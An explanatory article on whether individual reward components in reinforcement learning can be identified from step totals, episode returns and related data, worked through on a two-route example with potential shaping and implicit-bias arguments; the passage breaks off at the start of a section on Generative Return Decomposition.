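# Identifiability of individual reward components learned from summed returns

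## What does it mean to identify a reward component?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores each step the agent takes. Designers often compute it by adding several parts, called reward components. For example, a walking robot might gain points for moving forward and lose points for the energy its motors use. In many settings an observer sees only the sum, so different sets of components can account for the same observations. A component is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possibility for it.

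The problem arises in reward learning, where engineers infer a reward function from data such as scores or human judgements instead of writing it by hand. It also arises when a program stores only the total reward for each step and someone later needs the individual components, for instance to explain a decision or to change the weight given to energy use.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The reward function R assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to each transition (s, a, s′). A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, and an episode is a trajectory that runs from a starting state to a terminal state, after which no further reward arrives. The agent's policy,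 written π, is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance.

The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards. If r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on are the rewards on successive steps, the return is

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a reward that arrives one step later counts half as much, and two steps later a quarter as much.

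The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected (average) return of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a, and follows policy π from then on. The average is over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Many kinds of agents learn estimates of these values and then pick the action with the highest estimate.

Some definitions let the reward depend only on s and a, while *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets it depend on the next state as well. The wider definition admits more reward functions, so it leaves more room for ambiguity when transitions are random. The two definitions are equivalent when s and a determine the next state.

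### Rewards that are sums

A reward is additive if, on every transition,

R(s, a, s′) = R_1(s, a, s′) + … + R_k(s, a, s′).

The functions R_1, …, R_k are the components, and R is the total reward. Each component may itself be a complicated function of the state, and many standard test environments already have this additive form. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) list the components of several. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must settle on a landing pad. Its reward adds a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, separate penalties for using the main and side engines, and smaller terms for angle, position, velocity and the contact of each leg. The reward in Bipedal Walker, which simulates a two-legged robot, has four components: forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for its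 actions and a term that discourages head movement. The code for these environments already computed the reward as a sum, so the researchers only had to expose the terms.

Agents normally receive only the sum of their reward terms, not the separate values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a reward function for the video game Dota 2 that adds more than ten types of reward, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth.

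The additive structure passes from rewards to returns. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, and each reward is a sum of components, so one can collect the terms by component instead of by step. The return then equals the sum of k component returns, each of which counts one component only. Taking averages preserves sums too, which gives

Q^π(s, a) = Q_1^π(s, a) + … + Q_k^π(s, a),

where Q_i^π is the Q-value that counts component i alone. MacGlashan and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in which each component carries a weight: if R = w_1 R_1 + … + w_k R_k, the Q-values combine with the same weights. Changing a weight leaves the component Q-values of a fixed policy as they were. With every weight equal to 1, their formula reduces to the one above.

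### The two-route example

A small decision problem shows most of what can go wrong. The agent starts in state A and goes to either B or C, both of which lead only to the terminal state T. The problem is deterministic, with discount factor γ = 0.5. The reward has two components, one for the task and one for energy.

| Transition | Task | Energy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
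| A→C | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B→T | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C→T | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The return through B is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the return through C is −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0. The agent should therefore go through B.

B's whole advantage comes from energy. The task return is 0.5 × 4 = 2 on both routes, while the energy return is −1 through B and −2 through C, so the totals are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 − 2 = 0. Because the agent has no choices left after A, these component returns are also the component Q-values of the two actions at A. We can split the values further by time with the same linearity argument, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does. Through B, the energy part arrives on the first step and the task part on the second.

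The component Q-values add up in this way only if they are all for the same policy. Suppose C→T gave a task reward of 6 instead of 4. The best task return from A would then be 3, through C, and the best energy return would be −1, through B. These sum to 2, but no agent can get that return, because the total return of each route is 1.

This mistake has also appeared in agent design. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function, and had a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest summed Q-value. The agent reached a globally optimal policy when the subagents learned with Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following. It did not when each subagent used Q-learning on its own reward, because Q-learning estimates future value as though that reward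 alone would determine every later choice.

Juozapaitis and colleagues later found an example in a grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent with separately optimised components stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold Q-value included gold bars that it could still have fetched but that the combined policy never did fetch. The researchers proved that a corrected algorithm, which updates every component using the action with the highest summed value, converges to the right component Q-values when the agent keeps a table of values for each state and action.

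That algorithm needs the separate rewards as input. An observer who does not have them must find eight unknown values in the two-route example, because each of the four transitions has two components.

### When data identify a component

Skalse and colleagues make the question exact by treating a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If the data involve chance, f returns their probability distribution. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same result for both, so no observer who relies on f can tell them apart.

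The definition for one reward function extends to a list of k components. Component R_i is identifiable from f if any two lists that produce the same data also have the same R_i. The same test applies to anything computed from the components, such as their sum or a difference between two Q-values. For example, suppose an observer sees that the total reward on A→B is −1. The total is identifiable, but the task and energy components are not, because a task value of 0 with an energy value of −1 fits the data, and so does 5 with −6.

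How much remains open depends on what f records. Five kinds of data matter for additive rewards.

| Data source | What the observer sees | In the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Step totals | The total reward on each transition | −1, −2, 4, 4 |
| Whole-episode returns | The return of each complete episode | 1 through B, 0 through C |
| Component labels | An observation about one named component | Energy is −1 on A→B |
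| Reweighted totals | Totals after a known change of weights | With energy counted twice: −2, −4, 4, 4 |
| Comparisons | Which of two trajectories a judge prefers | B over C |

Component labels vary in how much information they give. The most informative are those in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), where the agent receives a separate number for each type of reward at every step, so the split on an observed step doesn't have to be inferred. A weaker label might give only the energy return of an episode, or a judgement about which of two routes uses less energy.

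A source that can be computed from another cannot be more informative about the components. Anyone who has the step totals and knows γ can compute the returns, so the returns add no information about the components. A noise-free ranking of episodes can be computed from their returns, so it has all the ambiguity of the returns, including potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. Skalse and colleagues prove this rule in general. They also prove that if neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either has alone.

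### Why more data may not help

Lack of identifiability is different from lack of data, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a sensor records the total reward on A→B with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.01. With enough readings, the observer can estimate the total as precisely as they like, but no number of readings can distinguish components of 0 and −1 from components of 5 and −6, because both pairs sum to −1.

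In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) asks whether a reward can be identified from an expert's behaviour before asking how to estimate it, because no estimator can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The data have the same distribution under both.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons. In its model, the log-odds of a judge's choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities) equal the difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a default lean towards one option. All three quantities are unknown. If judges prefer the route through B about 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. This fits a reward difference of 1 with full attention and no default lean, but it also fits two equally good routes with a default lean of 1 towards B. For any candidate rewards, some set of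 defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly, so a larger neural network or sample cannot show which candidate is right. A prior belief about rewards might lead a program to settle on one answer, but that choice would come from the prior, because every candidate fits the data equally well.

Even when a component is identifiable, an observer with plenty of data can infer it incorrectly if the learning algorithm relies on a wrong model of how the data arise. Skalse and colleagues assume that the model is correct, and they acknowledge that it rarely is for human demonstrations.

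### Counting equations

For additive rewards, much of the work comes down to linear equations. The total on A→B supplies one:

task(A→B) + energy(A→B) = −1.

The return through B supplies another, with four unknowns in it:

task(A→B) + energy(A→B) + 0.5 task(B→T) + 0.5 energy(B→T) = 1.

Numerical component labels and reweighted totals give equations of the same type, and comparisons may too. In a common model of a fallible judge, which Skalse and colleagues analyse, the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference between the two returns, so the choice frequencies determine that difference if the constant of proportionality is known. A judge who never errs gives only an inequality, which is less informative because B would still rank above C if their returns were 100 and 0.

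The rank of a system of linear equations is the largest number of its equations that are independent, meaning none of them follows from the others. If the system has a solution, that solution is unique exactly when the rank equals the number of unknowns. When the rank is smaller, the number of values left free to vary is the number of unknowns minus the rank.

In the two-route example, linear data identify all eight component values only if they include eight linearly independent equations. Identifying a single value can take far fewer. For example, one label that gives the energy on A→B identifies that value and, combined with the total for that transition, also determines its task value. The other six values may remain unidentified.

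Assumptions can also supply missing equations, and Kang distinguishes two kinds. A restriction rules out some reward functions that might have been true, as when an analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the state. A normalisation fixes a level by convention without limiting the preferences the model can represent. For example, economists who study repeated choices often set the reward of one designated action in each state to zero.

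Either can make a solution unique without making it correct. If an observer of the two-route example knew only the step totals and set energy to 0 on A→B by convention, the task value there would have to be −1. These values fit the total exactly, but the task value is off by 1 from the one the designer wrote.

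## What does the total reward at each step leave open?

Suppose an observer knows the total reward on every transition exactly. Take any list of components that fits these totals, and choose functions δ_1, …, δ_k that sum to zero on every transition. Adding each δ_i to R_i gives

(R_1 + δ_1) + … + (R_k + δ_k) = R_1 + … + R_k = R,

so the new list fits the data just as well. This is an offsetting change. The converse holds too. If two lists have the same total on every transition, their differences sum to zero there, so an offsetting change leads from one list to the other. Offsetting changes are therefore the whole of the ambiguity.

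On each transition, k − 1 of the δs are free, and the last must cancel their sum. A problem with N transitions therefore leaves (k − 1)N numbers open, which is 1 × 4 = 4 in the two-route example. We get the same count from the rank. The example has eight unknown values and four totals, and the four equations are independent because no two share an unknown, so the rank is 4 and 8 − 4 = 4 numbers remain open.

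The total reward at each step doesn't constrain any single component. Any functions can serve as k − 1 of the components, as long as the last one equals the total minus their sum. For example, an energy "penalty" of +100 on every transition fits the step totals if the task component is 100 below the total. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), which studies teams of cooperating agents, calls summation a one-way operator because the team reward doesn't determine the individual rewards that were added to produce it.

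### From mild changes to severe ones

Some offsetting changes do much less harm than others. The table shows four lists of components with the same totals for the two-route example. Each cell gives the task value, then the energy value. B's total return is 1 higher than C's, and the last row shows how much of that difference comes from each component.

| Transition | Total | Designer's components | Constant offset of 3 | Names swapped | Transfer at A |
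|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 0, −1 | 3, −4 | −1, 0 | 1, −2 |
| A→C | −2 | 0, −2 | 3, −5 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 7, −3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| C→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 7, −3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| B's advantage | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |

The mildest case is a constant offset, which involves only k − 1 free numbers however many transitions there are. Here it adds 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 to the task return of both routes, so it doesn't change how they compare. That depends on the routes being equally long. If the agent could also go straight from A to T in one step, the offset would add only 3 to that route's task return. A large enough offset would make the direct route look worst for the task and best for energy.

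The same problem arises in statistics with additive models, which predict a quantity by summing functions of separate inputs. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out that adding Δ to one function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. They note that this has made estimates unstable, with different starting values leading to different interpretations. A common remedy is centring, which makes each function average zero over the inputs and puts the overall level in a separate constant. Like any normalisation, centring can't recover the level a designer intended. According to *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), constant offsets are the only remaining ambiguity if the inputs are separate and vary independently, but step totals alone don't guarantee that these conditions hold.

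Swapping the components' names is a more serious problem. The sum doesn't show which component is the task and which is energy, and k components can be named in k! ways. A swap leaves the numbers unchanged but makes any explanation that uses the names wrong. In the table, B's advantage would then be attributed entirely to the task.

The most severe changes are arbitrary transfers, which can differ from one transition to the next. In the last column, a reward of 1 moves from energy to task on A→B and from task to energy on A→C. In the designer's components, B's only advantage is lower energy use, but the agent now appears to choose B because it is better for the task, despite using more energy.

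Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved that a related ambiguity in multi-agent learning is much less harmful. In their setting, each agent has a Q-value that depends on its own observation and action, and a program fits the sum of these values to a shared target by least squares. If the agents choose their actions independently and try all of them, the solution is unique except for a term w_i for each agent. These terms can be any functions of the agents' observations that sum to zero. They don't affect which action an agent prefers, because each agent's term is the same for every action that agent could take. A transfer between reward components, however, can favour one action over another in the same state, as the transfer at A does.

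### Two trivial splits

It is always possible to give each component an equal share of the reward, R/k, or to put the whole reward in one component and zero in the rest. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give both as examples of valid but uninteresting decompositions, because neither contains any information beyond the total. In the two-route example, the equal split gives each component the values −0.5, −1, 2 and 2, so each accounts for half of B's advantage.

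Trivial splits also occur in practice. Grimm and Singh's training objective favours components that an agent can collect separately, but in a small grid with a reward in each corner, one of their runs put all four rewards into a single component.

Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, found something similar when they trained reward networks for two agents using only the shared reward, which was 1 if at least one agent stood on a landmark. The networks had one component for each agent and a third for the pair. They fitted the total correctly, but the joint component accounted for all of it and the individual components were zero. After the researchers added a small penalty on the joint component, with a weight of 0.0001, the individual components became informative.

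The equal split also appears in the paper's Proposition 4. Zohar and colleagues divide a team into groups and assume that each group's summed Q-value never falls when any agent's own utility (a score for its local state and action) rises. Smaller groups can speed up learning, but the assumption may fail for them. The proposition shows that if the assumption holds for one division into groups, one can rewrite the rewards, keeping their total the same, so that it holds for any finer division.

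The proof replaces each agent's reward with the average reward of its original group. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form one group with rewards 3 and 1, and agents 3 and 4 form another with rewards 0 and 2. The new rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which still add up to 6. Each finer group's Q-value is a fixed positive fraction of the Q-value of the group it came from, so it rises and falls with the same utilities. If the original group is the whole team of n agents and the new groups are single agents, each agent receives 1/n of the team reward.

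The proposition works by discarding the differences within each original group, and the new rewards may depend on what the whole team does. A finer division that satisfies the assumption is therefore not evidence that it recovers the agents' individual contributions.

### What gradient descent picks in a table

Training has to settle on some solution even when the data do not determine one. Consider a program that stores one number for each component on each transition, and let x_1, …, x_k be the numbers for a transition whose total is R. Gradient descent adjusts each number in small steps that reduce an error, in this case

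L = ½ (x_1 + … + x_k − R)².

The derivative of L with respect to every x_i is the same:

∂L/∂x_i = x_1 + … + x_k − R = e.

Each update subtracts ηe from every number, where η is the step size. The difference between any two components therefore stays at its starting value. The sum changes by −kηe, which multiplies e by 1 − kη at each update, so the error shrinks to zero if η is between 0 and 2/k. By then, the components have shared the initial gap equally:

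final x_i = x_i(0) + (R − x_1(0) − … − x_k(0)) / k.

If every number starts at zero, this is R/k. On A→B, with a total of −1 and η = 0.25, the task and energy values both go from 0 to −0.25, then −0.375, and approach −0.5. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at −0.3 and −0.7, still 0.4 apart. Training reaches the designer's values of 0 and −1 only if the task value starts exactly 1 above the energy value.

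Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, described the general phenomenon as a frozen subspace, a set of directions in which gradient descent does not change the parameters. For a table of reward components, these directions are exactly the changes to components that cancel in the total.

Choosing the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares, leads to the same place. Write each component as x_i = R/k + d_i, where the d_i must sum to zero to preserve the total. Then

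x_1² + … + x_k² = R²/k + d_1² + … + d_k²,

because the cross terms cancel. The right-hand side is smallest when every d_i is zero, which is the equal split. On A→B, the equal split has a sum of squares of 0.5, against 1 for the designer's components.

A general result explains why the two methods agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, proves that gradient descent in continuous time, started from zero, finds the smallest-norm solution of any solvable system of linear equations. It moves only in directions that the equations constrain, so its solution never gains a component in the unconstrained directions. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) gives the version for discrete steps of fixed size.

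Some methods include the norm explicitly. *COSAC* (2026) fits a number for each action of each agent to the team's rewards, using ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squares. Adding 1 to all of one agent's numbers and subtracting 1 from all of another's would not change any predicted total. The ridge solution removes this freedom by making every agent's numbers add up to the same amount, regardless of what each agent contributed.

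### Why separate neural networks behave differently

With a separate neural network for each component, the derivative for a weight θ in network i is

∂L/∂θ = e × ∂R_i/∂θ.

All the networks share the error e, but the other factor depends on the network's design and its current weights. A small design change is enough to break the equal split. Suppose the task component is 2u and the energy component is v, where u and v are adjustable numbers that start at zero. The derivative for u is 2e, so each update changes u by −2ηe and the task component by −4ηe. The energy component changes by only −ηe. On A→B, training therefore ends with −0.8 for the task and −0.2 for energy, a 4:1 ratio that comes entirely from the factor of 2 in the code.

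Owhadi, Scovel and Yoo (2019), in *Kernel Mode Decomposition and programmable/interpretable regression networks*, give a general formula of this kind for recovering parts from their sum v:

w_i = Q_i (Q_1 + … + Q_k)⁻¹ v.

Here w_i is the estimate of part i, and Q_i encodes prior assumptions about that part, such as how smooth it is. If each Q_i is a single number, each part's share is proportional to its Q_i, and the example above corresponds to values of 4 and 1. The formula is closely linked to training in very wide networks, where gradient descent finds a smallest-norm solution under a norm that the architecture determines. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) shows that smallest-norm solutions differ from the results of training once networks learn new internal features, so no equally simple formula covers ordinary networks.

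The split also depends on the starting weights. If two networks have the same design, inputs and starting weights, they receive the same gradients and remain identical, which brings back the equal split. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) deals with this problem in a group of error-correcting decoders by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each starting weight. The noise makes the networks differ, but the differences have no connection to what the designer meant by task or energy.

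Experiments on ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, show how large the resulting offsets can be. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four regression datasets using only the error of their average prediction. The networks developed biases in opposite directions that cancelled in the average. Removing each network's constant bias typically eliminated around half of the disagreement between the networks.

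They attributed these biases to a term in the training objective that encourages disagreement. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) objects that disagreement does not by itself reduce the training error. If the correct answer is 0 and two networks predict 3 and −3, their average is correct, but it would also be correct if both predicted 0. The objection is sound for a fixed average. Changes to the networks' predictions that cancel out leave the error the same, so the size of the biases depends on the starting weights and the course of training.

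The evidence is mixed on whether joint training improves the combined prediction. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Jeffares and colleagues found that five jointly trained networks of one type reached 62.7% accuracy, while five trained independently reached 68.1%. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) found that joint training did better for groups of ten small networks on two simple tasks. Neither result shows whether the individual parts are correct, because changes to the parts that offset each other leave the combined prediction the same.

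### More transitions, more unknowns

Observing the same transition again only repeats an equation the observer already has. Each new transition adds one equation but k unknowns, one per reward component, so the number of free values grows as the data cover more transitions. With ten components, the totals leave 900 values free for 100 transitions and 9,000 for 1,000 transitions.

More data also does not remove the effect of the starting values. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that in linear regression, the part of the starting weights in unconstrained directions has no effect on predictive performance and cannot be identified from the data. Testing learned components against totals from new transitions therefore checks only their sum.

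If training runs with different starting weights fit the totals equally well but produce different components, the totals do not determine the components. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that they do, because tables that start from zero will agree on R/k every time.

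## What more is lost when only whole-episode returns are seen?

Many tasks come with one score per episode instead of one per step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* that judging whether a robot folded some clothes is often easier than reliably scoring each of its actions.

In the two-route example, such an observer knows that the return is 1 through B and 0 through C, but not the four step totals behind those returns. Writing r for the total reward on a transition, the observer has two equations in four unknowns:

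r(A→B) + 0.5 r(B→T) = 1

r(A→C) + 0.5 r(C→T) = 0

Two numbers therefore remain undetermined even before anyone tries to split the totals into components. They correspond to potential shaping, a well-known way of changing a reward.

### How shaping cancels along a trajectory

Choose a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state and is zero at terminal states. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

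R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping subtracts the potential of the state being left from each transition's reward and adds the discounted potential of the state being entered. Skalse and colleagues credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that such shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Over a trajectory, almost all of the added terms cancel. With three transitions, from s_0 to s_3, they are

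[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)].

The two terms in Φ(s_1) cancel, and so do the two in Φ(s_2), which leaves γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). The same happens at any length. If G is the return of a trajectory with n transitions under R, and G′ is its return under R′, then

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0).

In a complete episode, the last state is terminal, so Φ(s_n) = 0 and only −Φ(s_0) remains. A trajectory that never ends gives the same result when γ is below 1, because γⁿ goes to zero and Φ is bounded.

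Shaping therefore changes an episode's return only by the potential of its starting state. A zero-initial potential, which is zero at every possible starting state, changes no returns and only moves reward between earlier and later steps. In the two-route example, Φ must be zero at A and T but can take any value at B and C. Setting Φ(B) = 2 adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the reward for A→B and subtracts 2 from the reward for B→T, so the return through B changes by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

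### Why nothing else survives

Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.7 that the returns of all possible trajectories from the start determine a reward up to zero-initial potential shaping and arbitrary values on transitions unreachable from the start.

The cancellation above proves one direction. Zero-initial shaping does not change any return from the start, and rewards on unreachable transitions never enter those returns.

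For the other direction, suppose that R and R′ give the same return to every trajectory from the start. Pick a reachable state s, a path ζ of n transitions from a starting state to s, and any continuation ξ from s onwards. The whole trajectory has return G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under R and G′(ζ) + γⁿG′(ξ) under R′. These are equal, so

G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [G′(ζ) − G(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the continuation, so every continuation from s has the same gap between its two returns, which we call Φ(s). This gap is zero at a starting state, because the path ζ can then be empty, and at a terminal state, because no reward is left to collect.

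Now take a reachable transition from s to s′ and any continuation ξ′ from s′. Let ξ be the two joined together. The reward on the transition is the return of ξ minus γ times the return of ξ′, so

R′(s, a, s′) = [G(ξ) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(ξ′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R′ is thus a shaped version of R, with a potential that we can compute from the two rewards. Suppose the designer's totals are −1 on A→B and 4 on B→T, and someone proposes 1 and 0 instead. Both give a return of 1. The gap at B is 4 − 0 = 4, and the formula that uses the path from A gives the same value, (1 − (−1)) / 0.5 = 4.

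The theorem assumes exact returns for every possible trajectory. If no agent ever went through C, the observer would have only one equation, and three of the four totals could be chosen freely. Returns also contain no information about transitions the agent can't reach. If a state D leads to T but the agent can't get to D from A, the reward on D→T stays unknown, which matters if the task changes so that an episode starts at D.

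For a fixed start, whole-episode returns leave one free potential for each reachable state that is neither starting nor terminal. The ambiguity therefore grows with the number of states, not the number of transitions. A 10 by 10 grid with one start and one goal has more than 300 possible moves between neighbouring cells, but only 98 free potentials.

### From the total to the components

An observer who sees only total returns faces both kinds of ambiguity. Shaping can change the step totals, and offsetting changes to the components can then split each total among them in any way. With k components and N reachable transitions, this leaves (k − 1)N + M numbers undetermined.

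The observer can determine much more from a separate return for each component, such as the energy each episode used. Theorem 3.7 then applies to each component on its own, so component R_i is determined up to zero-initial shaping with its own potential Φ_i, which is called per-component shaping. This excludes the more damaging changes that step totals allow, because they would alter the component returns. For example, the task return through B would change from 2 to −1 if the names of task and energy were swapped, to 6.5 with a constant offset of 3, and to 3 if a reward of 1 were moved from energy to task on A→B.

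Seeing the step totals as well adds the condition that the components' potentials must sum to zero in every state. The table gives the number of free values for each kind of data.

| What the observer sees | Free values in general | In the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Step totals | (k − 1)N | 4 |
| Total returns | (k − 1)N + M | 6 |
| Component returns | kM | 4 |
| Step totals and component returns | (k − 1)M | 2 |

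In the example, step totals and component returns each leave four values free, but not the same four, so having both leaves fewer free than having either alone.

Even with both, the last two free values can badly distort the component rewards on individual steps. Let task be component 1 and energy component 2, and set Φ_1(B) = 2 and Φ_2(B) = −2, with both potentials zero at C. The energy component becomes −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2 on A→B and 0 − (−2) = 2 on B→T. The task component changes in the opposite direction on each step.

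| | Total | Designer's task, energy | Shaped task, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 0, −1 | 1, −2 |
| A→C | −2 | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| B→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| C→T | 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Return through B | 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Return through C | 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

Every total and component return is the same in both versions, but in the shaped version the agent appears to spend twice as much energy on its way to B and then earn energy back on the last step. Potentials of 200 and −200 would fit the data equally well, with an energy reward of 200 on B→T.

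Shaping does preserve comparisons between actions in the same state. Skalse and colleagues show that it lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows. In this example, the energy Q-value at B rises from 0 to 2, while both energy Q-values at A stay the same. The difference matters for explanations because they may compare actions or describe single steps.

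### What shrinks the freedom

The most direct remedy is to start episodes from more states. If some episodes start at B, their component returns are the rewards on B→T, which are 4 for the task and 0 for energy. The rewards on A→B then follow by subtraction, as 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 for the task and −1 − 0.5 × 0 = −1 for energy. Because B is now a starting state, the potentials Φ_1(B) and Φ_2(B) must be zero. If episodes start from every state, no shaping remains, and component returns determine every component on every reachable transition.

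Returns of partial episodes have a similar effect, because a partial episode can stop at a state whose potential isn't zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the returns of all possible partial trajectories determine the reward on every possible transition, since a single transition is a partial trajectory. An observer rarely needs all of these returns. In the example, the energy return of the first step through B is enough to fix Φ_2(B), because shaping would change that return by 0.5Φ_2(B).

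Restricting the reward to the state and action helps only if transitions are random, since otherwise the state and action already determine the next state. Suppose the agent has a single action at A, which leads to B or C with equal probability, and one reward r(A) covers both outcomes. Shaping would add 0.5Φ(B) in one case and 0.5Φ(C) in the other, so the two potentials must be equal, which leaves one free number in the total instead of two. An observer could then work out the difference between the rewards at B and C, but not their level. If the action could also end the episode immediately, Φ(B) and Φ(C) would both have to equal Φ(T), which is zero, and the ambiguity would disappear.

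This gain depends on seeing the return of each trajectory. An observer who knows only the average return of each policy loses it, because the averages allow any reward r(s, a) to change by γ times the expected potential of the next state, minus the potential of s. In the coin-toss example, Φ(B) and Φ(C) could differ again. The invariance Kang proves for expert behaviour has the same form as this change, up to the sign of the potential.

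Averages create a further ambiguity when the reward may depend on the next state. If an action is equally likely to lead to B or C, adding 1 to the reward for landing in B and subtracting 1 from the reward for landing in C leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that analyses limited to state-action rewards miss important structure of this sort. Returns of individual trajectories would reveal the change, since it raises the returns through B by 1 and lowers those through C by 1.

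Knowing the sign of a component narrows its possible values but does not determine them. If the energy reward can never be positive, then −Φ_2(B) ≤ 0 on B→T and −1 + 0.5Φ_2(B) ≤ 0 on A→B. Φ_2(B) must therefore lie between 0 and 2, so the energy reward on A→B lies between −1 and 0. This rules out the shaped version in the table, which has an energy reward of 2 on the last step.

A normalisation can also select one answer. Kang proves that the economists' convention of setting one action's reward to zero in each state makes the reward unique, given expert behaviour and known transition probabilities. A similar convention for the task component at B would put zero on B→T and 2 on A→B. The task return would still be 2, but the designer's reward of 4 for finishing would be lost.

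### Sums of independent draws

Statisticians have a more encouraging result for a problem that looks almost the same. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) covers how to predict a value for each item when the training data give only one number per group. In one version, a program is given the features of K items and the mean of their values, and fits a function so that the mean of its K predictions matches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues proved that with enough groups this recovers the true function, assuming independent draws, normally distributed noise and a correctly specified model.

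A short argument explains why. Suppose f and another function f + h predict the same mean for every group. Then

h(x_1) + h(x_2) + … + h(x_K) = 0

for essentially every combination of items. Keep all the items except x_1 fixed and replace x_1 with something else. The sum must still be zero, so h must have the same value for both items, and therefore for all items. K times that value is zero, which makes h zero everywhere. Knowing means or sums makes no difference here, because K is known.

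The experiments agreed with the theory. On six standard datasets, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was trained on the mean labels of groups of four items and came fairly close to its accuracy with individual labels. On a dataset about power plants, its mean squared error was 12.82, against 11.84 with individual labels. Labeling each item with its group's mean gave an error of 170.10.

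The step that changes one item while holding the rest fixed fails for trajectories. An agent that goes from A to B must then go from B to T, so A→B never appears in an episode without B→T. Because the second transition has half the weight of the first, adding 1 to the reward for A→B and subtracting 2 from the reward for B→T leaves every return unchanged. If two transitions could be drawn independently and added with weights 1 and 0.5, some draws would contain A→B twice. Their sum would be −1.5, which gives a reward of −1 for A→B.

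Zhang, Wu and colleagues formed groups at random in their experiments. They warn that their theory may not hold when items in a group are related, though such relations can sometimes make group data more informative. In a Markov decision process, however, the link between successive states makes shaping invisible.

### Generative Return Decomposition

*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) makes an influential claim that appears to contradict all this. Its Proposition 1 states that the true reward at each step is identifiable from states, actions and returns, under two assumptions that connect cause and effect with statistical independence. The paper introduces Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), a method for agents that receive a single reward at the end of each episode. GRD trains a network to predict a reward for each step so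 that the predictions add up to the observed return, and it learns which parts of the state and action influence the reward. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards.

The proof writes the reward on step t as a weighted sum of features plus noise,

r_t = Wᵀφ(s_t, a_t) + ε_t,

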